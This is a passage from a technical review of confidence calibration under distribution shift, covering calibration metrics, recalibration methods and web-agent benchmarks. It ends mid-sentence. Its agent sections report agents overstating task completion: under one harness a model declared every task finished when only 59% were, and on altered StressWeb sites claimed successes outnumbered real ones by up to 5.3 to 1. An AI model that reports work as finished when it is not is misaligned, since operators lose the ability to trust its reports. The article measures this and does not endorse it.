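# How Confidence Calibration Degrades Under Distribution Shift, and What This Means for AI Agents

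## Calibration, confidence signals and distribution shift

A predictive system is calibrated when its confidence in its outputs matches how often they turn out to be right. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applies the same standard to image and text classifiers, so of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct.

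Calibration holds only relative to some set of cases. A forecaster whose percentages are right for Dublin may get them badly wrong in Singapore. Distribution shift is the move from the cases developers used to train or adjust a system's confidence (the source) to the different cases people use it on (the target). It usually makes calibration worse, because the adjustment fits the source. Researchers first studied this in classifiers, programs that assign a picture or a sentence to one label from a fixed list. Work on AI agents is much younger. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, collected 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents and found almost nothing about agents from before 2024.

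### Agents, runs and success

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that makes plans, works through multi-step tasks and acts on its environment, for example by creating files or doing things on the web, with little or no human oversight. The agents discussed here are built around a large language model with tools such as memory, a computer interface and web browsers (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). At each step, the model receives the history so far and produces an action, such as a click, a search or a call to other software. The environment returns an observation, the history grows by one entry, and the loop repeats.

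A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the first action to the final outcome (many papers call it a trajectory). Each run either succeeds or fails, according to the task's criteria. For example, a run in which the agent opens the wrong page, goes back and then books the right ticket is a success.

Measuring an agent's calibration requires deciding whether each run succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents, where success means that the program passes its tests. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) uses a second language model as judge, which agreed with human experts on 90 to 95% of the runs they checked. If a judge mislabels one run in ten or twenty, calibration errors of a few percentage points are hard to interpret.

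### Where the confidence comes from

A confidence signal is any number that people read as the probability that an answer, an action or a whole run is correct. The signal that takes the least computation comes from token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probabilities of the tokens it emitted, usually averaged on a logarithmic scale, give a score for the output. For an agent, the average can cover the final step alone or every step of the run. This method works only if developers expose the probabilities, and the score depends on wording as well as correctness. For example, Lin and colleagues note that a model may split probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which looks like doubt even though both strings give the same answer. A variant avoids some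 of this problem by showing the model the question and its own proposed answer, then reading the probability it gives to the word "True".

Agreement among repeated answers needs only the text. Put the same question to the model ten times, and the share of samples that match the most common answer is a confidence signal. A refinement, semantic entropy, first groups the samples by meaning and then computes

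$$SE = -\sum_{C} p(C)\,\log p(C),$$

where p(C) is the share of probability, or simply of samples, in group C. Ten samples that all mean the same thing give 0; a seven-to-three split gives 0.61. (That is no longer a probability, so it needs a conversion before anyone can call it calibrated.) The method carries over awkwardly to actions. As Lin and colleagues point out, two different database queries may return the same result, while two identical calls to a web service may return different results once the environment has changed. Repeating whole runs also multiplies the bill by the number of repeats.

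Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model writes out on request. Kaddour and colleagues collected these probabilities before a coding run, at the quarter, half and three-quarter marks, and after it. Any model that produces text can supply them easily, so they are popular for agents built on closed commercial models. They depend on how the request is worded and tend to be high, round numbers.

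A probe is a small predictor, often linear, that uses a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its output, to estimate whether an answer is right. Researchers train it on activations from answers they have already marked right or wrong. Running a probe takes almost no compute, but it requires access to the activations, which customers of a closed model don't have.

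Finally, developers can train a calibrator on records of past runs. Zhang and colleagues built one called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It condenses the token probabilities of a run into 48 numbers that describe how the probabilities change from step to step, how unstable they are within a step, what the first and last steps look like, and how long the run is. Logistic regression turns these into a confidence c = σ(w·x + b), where x holds the 48 numbers, w and b are fitted to past successes and failures, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model is deliberately simple because labeled runs are scarce. Neural networks that took in the raw sequence overfitted or gave erratic results when trained on 100 to 400 labeled runs from a set of factual questions.

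Some of these signals apply to a single action and others to the whole run, and multiplying the per-action signals does not produce the signal for the run. Lin and colleagues prove this with a coin-flip example. Suppose a single coin flip decides a two-step run, and both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. Confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated, yet the product is 0.25 and the run succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25 but the run never succeeds.

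### Two properties of a confidence signal

Write c for the confidence and Y for the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The signal is calibrated if P(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that it takes. With a finite number of cases researchers approximate this by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort n cases into M bins by confidence and average the gap between success rate and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

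$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Suppose an agent has made 200 runs on a familiar website. It gave 100 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 81 succeeded; it gave the other 100 a confidence of 0.6, and 54 succeeded. The gaps are 0.09 and 0.06, so ECE is 0.075. The agent is mildly overconfident, but ECE ignores the direction of the gaps and would also be 0.075 if the agent were underconfident by the same amounts. In addition, errors in opposite directions cancel if they fall in the same bin, the choice of bins can change which of two methods looks better, and small samples inflate ECE.

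The more serious problem is that ECE doesn't measure whether the confidence scores are useful. Of the 200 runs, 135 succeeded. If every score were replaced with 0.675, ECE would fall from 0.075 to zero, but the scores would no longer help anyone decide which runs to double-check. Lin and colleagues and Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, both warn that a constant forecast at the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

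The constant forecast lacks discrimination, the tendency to assign higher confidence to successes than to failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The 135 successes and 65 failures on the familiar site make 8,775 pairs. The success has higher confidence in 3,726 of them and the two tie in 4,023, which gives (3,726 + 2,011.5) / 8,775, or about 0.65. AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ranked, not on their level, so halving every one would leave it unchanged.

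The Brier score covers both properties at once. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - Y_i)^2$$

The Brier score splits into uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate, resolution grows as success rates differ more between groups with different confidence scores, and reliability is the squared calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. The agent's own confidences have a Brier score of 0.207, slightly better than the constant forecast's 0.219. Because the Brier score combines all three terms, it can fall either because the signal improved or because the tasks became so easy that nearly every run succeeds.

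The gap between the two properties also appears in real agents. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex estimate whether patches from a coding agent built on the same model would pass, over 100 software tasks. The average estimate was 73% and the success rate was 35%, with an ECE of 0.42. Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset to a model's raw scores, cut the ECE to 0.01. It could not raise the AUROC of 0.58, because it preserves the order of the scores. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes the chance level of 0.5, so the rescaled probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated but may rank the patches no better than chance.

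Suppose the invented agent does another 200 runs on a new website, with the same split of confidences. Now 50 of the runs at 0.9 succeed, and 30 of the runs at 0.6 succeed.

| | Familiar site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Successes at confidence 0.9 | 81 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Successes at confidence 0.6 | 54 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| ECE | 0.075 | 0.35 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.355 |
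| Reliability part of the Brier score | 0.006 | 0.125 |

The probabilities are now badly wrong, but the ranking has barely changed; with samples this small, chance alone could account for a drop of 0.05 in AUROC. The practical effect depends on how people use the confidence scores. An operator who lets every run at 0.9 through unchecked, expecting one failure in ten, now gets one in two. An operator who has time to review only half the runs, and picks the ones at 0.6, is still reviewing the half more likely to fail.

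### Kinds of shift

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) characterizes an agent by its environment and the actions it can take there. Either can change while the underlying model stays the same.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of success on any given input does not. For example, an agent might place orders at an online shop. In December, gift orders to several addresses, which are harder, rise from a tenth of its requests to half. The agent is as good at each kind of order as it was in June, but it gets more of the hard ones.

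Concept shift means that the same input now has a different probability of success. For example, suppose the shop changes its checkout so that a button that used to apply a discount code now submits the order. The request and the page look the same as last week, but clicking the button now makes the run fail. Old records of that button are no longer good evidence, whereas old records of gift orders are still good evidence in December.

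Domain shift is a change of subject, site, task or environment, and it may alter both the inputs and how they relate to success. When the agent moves from the shop to an airline's booking site, the pages are unfamiliar. Picking the cheapest option on the list worked well at the shop, but it goes wrong here when a baggage fee appears two screens later. The move to a new website in the 200-run example is a domain shift.

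Researchers often use these terms more loosely than the definitions allow. For example, Ovadia and colleagues use "covariate shift" for test photographs that they blurred or otherwise distorted, as long as the correct label was still among those the classifier could choose.

### Temperature scaling, ensembles and conformal prediction

Recalibration means adjusting confidence after training, using cases with known outcomes. The simplest version, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a single number T, fitted on held-out cases, before converting them into probabilities. With T = 2, a yes-or-no confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.55. A classifier's top label stays the same, so its accuracy does not change. When Zhang and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the final-step token probabilities of agents answering GPQA, a set of hard science questions,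 ECE fell from 0.424 to 0.139 and AUROC went from 0.614 to 0.610.

Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, T, and in the yes-or-no case no value of T can move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. It therefore couldn't bring the 0.6 group on the new website down to its true rate of 0.3. Platt scaling could, because it also has an offset, but only after someone had collected outcomes from the new site. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test cases all come from the same distribution.

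An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several separately trained models. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten networks on the same data from different random starting points. When the members disagree, the average is less extreme than the prediction of a single confident member, and they may well disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Most people can't train ten large language models, so language-model researchers use substitutes, such as several small add-on modules for one shared model.

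Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one answer with a probability. With 99 past cases, for example, it scores how badly the model's prediction fit the true answer in each case and finds the 90th smallest score. For a new case, it keeps every answer whose score is no higher than that. The set then contains the true answer at least 90% of the time on average, provided the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the sets are larger. Exchangeability is hard to satisfy for an agent, even on a familiar website, because each action changes what the agent encounters next.

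## Why calibration fails on new inputs, and what a new website or tool changes

Calibration is a property of averages, and an average depends on the mix of cases behind it. Suppose an agent estimates, on each page it opens, the chance that its next click will be right. If its estimates are calibrated, clicks on pages where it estimates 80% are right 80% of the time overall, but not necessarily on each of those pages.

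### The average behind a score

Let s(x) be the score for an input x, and let h(x) be the true probability of success on that input. The score is calibrated on the source if, for every value p that it takes,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[\,h(X)\mid s(X)=p\,]=p.$$

A classifier can be calibrated even when it gives the same score to very different cases. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) imagine a classifier that gives a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer. If half of the group certainly has cancer and the other half has a 20% risk, the classifier is perfectly calibrated even though its 60% estimate is wrong for every patient.

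Under covariate shift h(x) stays the same, but the inputs arrive in different proportions. Let w(x) be how common x is on the target divided by how common it is on the source. The success rate among target inputs with score p is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[h\mid s=p]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,h\mid s=p]}{\mathbb{E}[w\mid s=p]}=p+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,h\mid s=p)}{\mathbb{E}[w\mid s=p]},$$

where the averages and the covariance after the first equals sign run over source inputs. The last fraction is the calibration error that the shift causes. It is zero when the inputs that became more common are, on the whole, no easier or harder than the others with the same score. A shop that sells more red scarves than blue ones in December does no damage if color makes no difference to the agent.

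Suppose a model is calibrated on its source data, and let h(x) be its true chance of success on input x. If h varies among the inputs that share a confidence score p, some shift will break the calibration. For example, a shift that keeps only the inputs with h above p, or only those with h below p, moves the success rate away from p. Calibration survives every reweighting of the source inputs only if h is constant within each group that shares a score. Because each group is calibrated, that constant must equal the group's score, so s(x) = h(x) for every source input, where s(x) is the model's score.

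Suppose the agent's clicks succeed 90% of the time on familiar pages and 60% on unfamiliar ones, and both kinds get a score of 0.8. When the developers calibrated the score, two thirds of the pages were familiar, so the success rate was 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.8. With a different mix of pages, the success rate would no longer match the score.

| Share of familiar pages | Success rate at score 0.8 |
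|---|---|
| All | 90% |
| Two thirds (source) | 80% |
| One third | 70% |
| None | 60% |

The agent is exactly as good at each kind of page as it was before. It had no calibration error on the source, so more source data in the same mix would not have exposed one. The developers could, however, have found the spread within the group. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the loss from this spread the grouping loss, and they use a known result that splits the Brier score into calibration error, grouping loss and an irreducible part. In this example the three are 0, 0.02 and 0.14. A grouping loss of 0.02 on the source is enough for the confidence score to be 20 percentage points too high on a site without familiar pages.

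Shift can also make scores too low. In *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Pampari and Ermon (2020) built an artificial two-class problem in which the probability of a positive label depends on one coordinate of the input. That relationship is the same in the source and target data, and only the distribution of inputs differs. They deliberately used a classifier that couldn't match the true probabilities, and recalibrated it on the source. Of the source points then scored between 0.7 and 0.8, 70 to 80% were positive, as calibration requires, but nearly all the target points in that range were positive. Pampari and Ermon point out that a classifier that had learned the true probabilities would have been calibrated on both.

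Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether trained networks have this hidden spread. They took all the inputs with roughly the same score, split them into regions according to the network's internal features, and compared success rates between regions on held-out data. They ran this test on 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. On ordinary ImageNet pictures they found little or no spread. On 30,000 images of paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and the like, most of the networks had a lot of it. Recalibration did not remove the spread, because it gives all inputs with the same score the same new score. They found the same pattern in a language model trained to recognize five topics of questions. It showed spread on five other topics, but none that they could detect on the five it was trained on.

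The method gives only a lower bound, so the spread within the ordinary photographs may be larger than it found. If that spread is small, though, changing the proportions of those photographs can't do much harm, and the trouble with paintings and toys probably comes from inputs unlike anything in the source data. Recalibrating on paintings and toys together also produces a score that suits that mix and may fail again when the share of paintings changes.

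Theorists have worked out when a weaker condition than s(x) = h(x) is enough. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within each of many overlapping groups, not just overall. For this calibration to carry over to a target distribution, *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) requires the family of groups to be rich enough to include the reweighting that the shift introduces. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) requires the ratio w to be well approximated within that family. In the page example, a developer who calibrates familiar and unfamiliar pages separately stays calibrated on any mix of the two, but only if the developer has already thought to record which pages are familiar.

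### Inputs unlike anything in the source

Some pages on a new site have no counterpart in the source, so w(x) has a zero in its denominator for those pages. Researchers who correct for covariate shift generally assume this doesn't happen. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), for example, requires any input that is common in the target to have a non-negligible probability in the source.

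I'm not sure any cleverness gets around the problem without outside knowledge.

 

Two airline sites can look identical even though an agent's clicks succeed 90% of the time on one and 30% on the other. Any method that uses only the agent's earlier records from a shopping site and the look of the new pages has the same inputs in both cases. It therefore gives both sites the same confidence, which is badly wrong for at least one of them.

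The confidence that a network produces on such inputs depends on how it extrapolates, and some networks extrapolate toward certainty. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A network of this kind divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear (plus a constant) within each. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. At some point αx enters a region that it never leaves again, and from there the raw score of class k is

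$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,v_k\!\cdot x+a_k.$$

Unless two classes have identical coefficients, the gap between the top class's raw score and the runner-up's almost always grows in proportion to α, so the top class's probability approaches 1. With two classes, equal constants and a gap that grows by 0.2 per unit of α, confidence is 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. Temperature scaling with T = 2 halves the gap, so confidence reaches 0.99995 at α = 100 instead.

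Hein and colleagues also showed that radial basis function networks avoid this overconfidence. Their raw scores fade with distance from stored training points, so far from the data they give every class about the same probability. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that an ordinary network can be given an extra class to which it assigns its confidence far from its data.

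The theorem applies only loosely to agents. It assumes inputs can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly cover images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, and it doesn't cover the attention layers of a language model. It does apply almost exactly to a calibrator that uses logistic regression, like the one Zhang and colleagues fitted to records of runs. Suppose the recorded runs have 5 to 20 steps, and each extra step lowers the log-odds of success by 0.1. If the calibrator gives a run a 0.5 chance of success at step 20, it gives the run a 0.001 chance at step 90, even though the records contain no run that long. If each step raised the log-odds by 0.1 instead, the chance at step 90 would be 0.999.

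### Old corrections and changed rules

Recalibration can also fail on new inputs because it corrects for the errors the model made on the source data. Suppose a model's raw confidence is 0.9 on source cases where it succeeds 75% of the time. Temperature scaling with T = 2 lowers the confidence to 0.75. If the raw confidence is still 0.9 on a new site but the model succeeds only 50% of the time, the corrected confidence is 25 points too high, compared with 40 points without the correction. If the model instead succeeds 90% of the time, the raw confidence is accurate and the corrected confidence is 15 points too low.

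Pampari and Ermon found that, in an artificial problem, recalibrating on the source data left the predicted probabilities on the target data further from the truth than not recalibrating. They also adapted a network that recognizes handwritten digits to a different collection of digits, using unlabeled examples. It reached 70% accuracy on the new digits but was still poorly calibrated on them after temperature scaling on the original ones. In the image tests of Ovadia and colleagues, temperature scaling gave low calibration error for mild distortions and much higher error for severe ones.

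Concept shift, such as a tool starting to behave differently, is harder to correct than covariate shift. Anyone who knows the new proportions of cases can correct for covariate shift by reweighting the old outcomes, but a weighted average of old success rates always lies between the lowest and highest of them. If a discount button worked at least 95% of the time in every kind of old case and now never works, no choice of weights can produce the new rate of 0%.

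### Damage to the ranking

A shift also harms discrimination when it changes the order of the success rates rather than only their level. A badly fitted temperature harms only the probabilities, because it keeps yes-or-no confidences in the same order. A new site that makes every task somewhat harder usually has a similar effect, as in the 200-run example.

Covariate shift can reverse the ranking of confidence scores if success rates vary enough among pages with the same score. Take the pages that score 0.8 and add an equal number that score 0.7, each with a 70% chance of success. On the source, the agent succeeds on 80% of the first group and 70% of the second, and AUROC is 0.57. On a site without familiar pages, it succeeds on 60% of the first group and still 70% of the second. The pages with the higher score are now less likely to succeed, and AUROC is 0.45.

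AUROC can fall even when every probability stays correct. Suppose s(x) = h(x), and half the tasks have a success probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. AUROC is 0.90. If the agent moves to a site where the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, AUROC drops to 0.60 because the tasks are more alike, although the signal is still as good as possible. So a lower AUROC on a new website doesn't prove that the confidence signal got worse.

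Extrapolation toward certainty tends to damage both calibration and the ranking of answers by confidence. Confidence rises with distance from the training data whether or not the answers are right, so wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs can rank above right answers on familiar ones. Concept shift often damages both too, because it changes the outcomes of some actions and not others. For example, the discount button keeps the high score it earned under the old rule, so it ranks as the safest action even though it is now the worst.

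### What changes for an agent

An agent's environment can change in at least four ways, and they don't all leave the old records equally useful.

| Change | Example | Kind of shift | Can the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page appearance | A redesign moves the discount field | Usually covariate shift, often to pages unlike the source | Yes |
| Tool behavior | The discount button now submits the order | Concept shift | Only after acting, if then |
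| Software version | An update renames a menu and alters what it exports | Both | In part |
| Criterion of success | The shop's owner starts to count late orders as failures | Concept shift | No, unless the instructions mention it |

Moving to a new website usually brings the first three at once. *Mind2Web* (2023), a collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, was an early attempt to measure the effect. Its developers trained models on 1,009 tasks from 73 sites and tested them on three sets of new tasks. On sites used in training, the best model chose both the right element and the right operation in 52.0% of steps. It did so in 38.9% of steps on new sites in familiar domains and 39.6% in new domains. Since new domains were no harder than new sites in familiar ones, the developers attributed most of the difficulty to site design and interaction logic.

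Those figures are weak evidence of what current agents can do, and they are also a flawed measure of the effect of unfamiliarity. *AdaptAgent* (2024) points out that many of the test tasks on the known sites closely resembled training tasks, which may have inflated the 52.0%. Some of the drop may also have come from differences in difficulty between the test sets. GPT-4 received three worked examples and no training on the collection, yet its step success fell from 36.2% on the known sites to 30.1% on the new ones and 26.4% in the new domains. That comparison used 50 tasks per set, and GPT-3.5 showed no such decline.

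*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner experiment that keeps the task the same and changes one thing about the site. It uses 149 tasks on ten generated, working websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service. Eight models from 2025 attempted every task on the unaltered site and on six altered versions. The score is the share of intermediate checkpoints passed, not the share of whole tasks completed.

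| Version of the site | Average share of checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
| Clean | about 54% |
| Clutter and decoys in the page's code | 50% |
| Elements rotated, resized or moved | 46% |
| Actions fail at random, 35% of the time | 46% |
| Pop-ups interrupt | 43% |
| Some clicks need a double click, and the page says so | 31% |
| Some clicks need a double click, without notice | 26% |

Graduate students passed every checkpoint in every version, so the tasks were still feasible. The models lost 4 to 8 points when the appearance changed and up to 28 when a click rule changed. Bai and colleagues tested only one strength of each alteration, and a harsher redesign would presumably lower scores further. Still, the larger loss came from concept shift, where old records are least useful.

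The effect of a change in appearance can also depend on whether the agent reads screenshots or text. *TimeWarp* (2026) rebuilds the same sites in six versions from different eras of web design. The oldest versions have awkward layouts, with search boxes at the bottom of the page, but their underlying code is simpler, which can make them easier for an agent that works from text.

It's also hard to know what counts as new, because a site can be absent from the calibration data but present in the language model's training data. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) uses six Russian-language mock sites designed to limit this overlap, with no brand names, neutral addresses, and invented authors and titles in the bookshop. Its software can also swap a single control, such as a pop-up calendar for a typed date, without changing the instructions or the test for success. The researchers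 haven't yet published separate success rates for the swapped controls.

Published results show that the reliability of an agent's claim to have finished a task can depend heavily on its harness, the program that connects the model to the browser. With a harness called OpenManus, GPT-5.6-luna declared all 152 tasks finished, but the sites' own logs confirmed only 59% of them. With OpenHands, the same model declared 97 tasks finished, of which 92 were, and 3 of the other 55 had also succeeded. Treated as a crude confidence signal, "finished" has an AUROC of 0.94 under OpenHands and 0.5 under OpenManus, where the model declared every task finished. Each figure comes from one pass through the tasks, and part of the difference may arise because crashed runs count as not finished. Still, anyone who had learned under OpenHands that "finished" means a 95% chance of success would be far too confident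 after switching to OpenManus.

The right confidence can depend as much on how success is defined as on what is on the screen. *Mind2Web*'s best model got 52.0% of steps right on known sites but completed only 5.2% of tasks without an error, so a confidence of 0.5 would be about right for a step but far too high for a whole task. In one of Emelyanov and colleagues' train-booking tasks, an agent that picks the wrong fare meets six of seven conditions and scores zero. With partial credit, the same run would score 86%.

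### Inputs the agent chooses for itself

A classifier benchmark uses a fixed set of pictures, so the classifier's answers don't affect which pictures it sees. An agent's clicks decide which pages it sees next, so a change to some pages can alter how often it sees others. Suppose the earlier agent, which succeeds on 90% of familiar pages and 60% of unfamiliar ones, always reaches a familiar page after a right click and an unfamiliar page after a wrong one. In the long run, one page in seven is unfamiliar. If a redesign lowers success on familiar pages to 80%, the share of unfamiliar pages rises to one in four, even though those pages haven't changed. The success rate per click falls from 86% to 75%, and about a fifth of that fall comes from the new mix of pages. *Mind2Web* scores each step separately and supplies the correct earlier actions, so it can't capture this effect.

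An agent's choices also limit what it can learn about a new place. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out tasks in text-based games, then quizzed them about their surroundings. GPT-5.1 answered 63% of the questions about where things were, but only 36% of those about hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked, which an agent can discover only by trying to open it. Liu and colleagues blame a reluctance to explore. They varied the size of the environments but not their familiarity, so the result doesn't measure the effect of a shift.

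An agent has an advantage over a classifier because it can get a response. A "page not found" message or a rejected form is evidence, available before the run is over, that the old assumptions don't hold here. But agents may not use this evidence well. When the page in Bai and colleagues' experiment stated that some clicks needed a double click, the models recovered only about 5 of the 28 points they had lost when the rule was unannounced. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 29% to 39% of checkpoints, while GLM-4.6V stayed at about 21%.

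Many failures produce no message. *WAREX (2025)* criticizes existing benchmarks for assuming that websites and networks never fail, and reports severe drops in performance when they do. A click that appears to do nothing is ambiguous. If the server dropped the click, the agent should try again, but if the rule has changed, it should try something else. Under the unannounced double-click rule, 96% of runs contained the same action at least twice in a row, compared with 58% on the clean sites, and one agent repeated an action 92 times. Average run length rose from 62 steps to 91, out of a maximum of 100. A calibrator that uses run length as an input would then receive values outside the range of its clean-site records.

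A confidence signal that fell in step with success would stay calibrated, so these drops in success are not calibration failures by themselves. But ECE is always at least the gap between average confidence and the success rate. If an agent's average confidence stays at 54% while its success rate falls to 26%, its ECE is at least 0.28. Bai and colleagues collected only the agents' claims of success, not probabilities. Claims already outnumbered successes on the clean sites, and the excess grew most when the click rules changed. In the worst case there were 5.3 claimed successes for every real one, so fewer than one claim in five can have been true.

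## What classifier benchmarks measured, and which methods held up

The agents on the altered websites gave no probabilities, so nobody could calculate their calibration error. Classifiers give a probability with every label, so researchers can measure the error directly after altering the inputs by a known amount and keeping the correct labels.

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked surprisingly well on most of their image and document datasets, but they assumed the test data would resemble the data they fitted it to. Two years later, Ovadia and colleagues ran what they believed to be the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data.

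### The 2019 benchmark

The researchers used photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. They distorted the test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each, which made 80 damaged copies of each test set. They also rotated handwritten digits from the MNIST collection or shifted them sideways. They trained a text classifier on ten newsgroup topics and tested it on posts from ten others. They also replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random values in a set of 37 million online ads used to predict clicks.

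The comparison included an unmodified network, the same network with temperature scaling, an ensemble of ten networks, and two methods that get varied predictions from a single network. The first, dropout, switches off a random part of the network. Developers normally use it only during training, but Ovadia and colleagues kept it on at prediction time and averaged the predictions from 128 passes over each photograph. The second, stochastic variational inference, learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, draws new weights for each pass, and averages the results. Both methods have versions that need less computation because they apply the randomness only to the last layer.

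The table gives each method's ECE over the 80 damaged copies, including the lower and upper quartiles.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
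| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run | not run |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

With every method, accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions got stronger. Good calibration on clean images did not ensure good calibration on distorted ones. Temperature scaling showed this most clearly, cutting the unmodified network's median ECE on CIFAR-10 by 61% but the upper quartile by only 38%. On ImageNet the cuts were 29% and 21%. The network becomes more overconfident as the distortion increases, but the fitted temperature stays the same.

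Ensembles had slightly higher calibration error than temperature scaling and dropout under mild shift on CIFAR-10, but clearly lower error under severe shift. On ImageNet, the upper quartile of their calibration error was less than half that of the next best method. They also had the highest accuracy under shift. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether this was just the effect of having more parameters by training single networks with twice as many filters. The wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated on moderately or badly corrupted images. Ensembles of up to 50 networks did better still, but five networks gave most of the gain.

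Dropout's median ECE was nearly as good as the ensemble's, but its median Brier score on ImageNet was 0.754, worse than 0.733 for the unmodified network, 0.726 with temperature scaling and 0.667 for the ensemble. (With many classes, the Brier score sums the squared errors across all of them, so it can reach 2.) Dropout improved calibration but made the predictions worse overall, presumably because the probabilities carried less information about which label was right. Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling, but it did not do so on median Brier score for ImageNet.

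On MNIST, variational inference had by far the best Brier score on strongly shifted digits, although it had the lowest accuracy on clean ones. It did not scale well. To get it to work on CIFAR-10, the team applied it to only one layer in each block of the network, removed a standard normalization step and tuned the starting values carefully. Even then, it beat temperature scaling on Brier score but not on ECE. The team found it hard to get working on ImageNet, and the version they ran there, which applied it only to the last layer, was about as badly calibrated as the unmodified network.

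It failed completely on the advertising data. Its ECE was 0.254 at all three quartiles, about the share of ads that people clicked. A model that always predicted "no click" with near certainty would have the same ECE.

### Text and advertising data

ECE can't be calculated for the newsgroup test, because a post about an unfamiliar topic has no correct label among the ten the classifier can assign. Ovadia and colleagues instead measured whether uncertainty rose. Only ensembles consistently gave less certain predictions on unfamiliar topics than on familiar ones. On a mix of familiar and unfamiliar posts, ensembles also had the highest accuracy among predictions above a given confidence. Temperature scaling barely raised uncertainty on the unfamiliar topics, and both last-layer methods did worse than the unmodified network.

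The text results also favor ensembles, as the photograph results do, but they measure discrimination rather than calibration. A similar test on DNA sequences shows that even the best method can perform poorly. The classifiers were trained on ten classes of bacteria and tested on sequences from those classes and 60 others. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

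Ensembles led in calibration except on the advertising data, where their median ECE was 0.100, compared with 0.097 for the unmodified network and 0.085 for dropout. Temperature scaling had a median ECE of 0.113 there, and it was also worse than the unmodified network at the other two quartiles. Ensembles were still the best at ranking clicks above non-clicks at most strengths of shift. They also had the best Brier score until about 60% of the categorical entries were random, after which dropout scored better.

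These differences are small in practice. The median Brier scores were 0.385 for the unmodified network, 0.373 for dropout and 0.366 for ensembles, while always forecasting the overall click rate of about 25% would score roughly 0.38 on the same scale. At a typical level of damage, the unmodified network was therefore no more useful than a constant forecast.

### Why averaging helps, and when the members err together

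Suppose three networks look at a picture and give the label "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.25. Their average is 0.60. If the picture isn't a cat, the average has a squared error of 0.36, while the three networks have a mean squared error of 0.44. If it is a cat, the figures are 0.16 and 0.24. The gain is 0.08 either way, and this follows from an identity that holds for any M networks with probabilities p₁ to p_M and average p̄:

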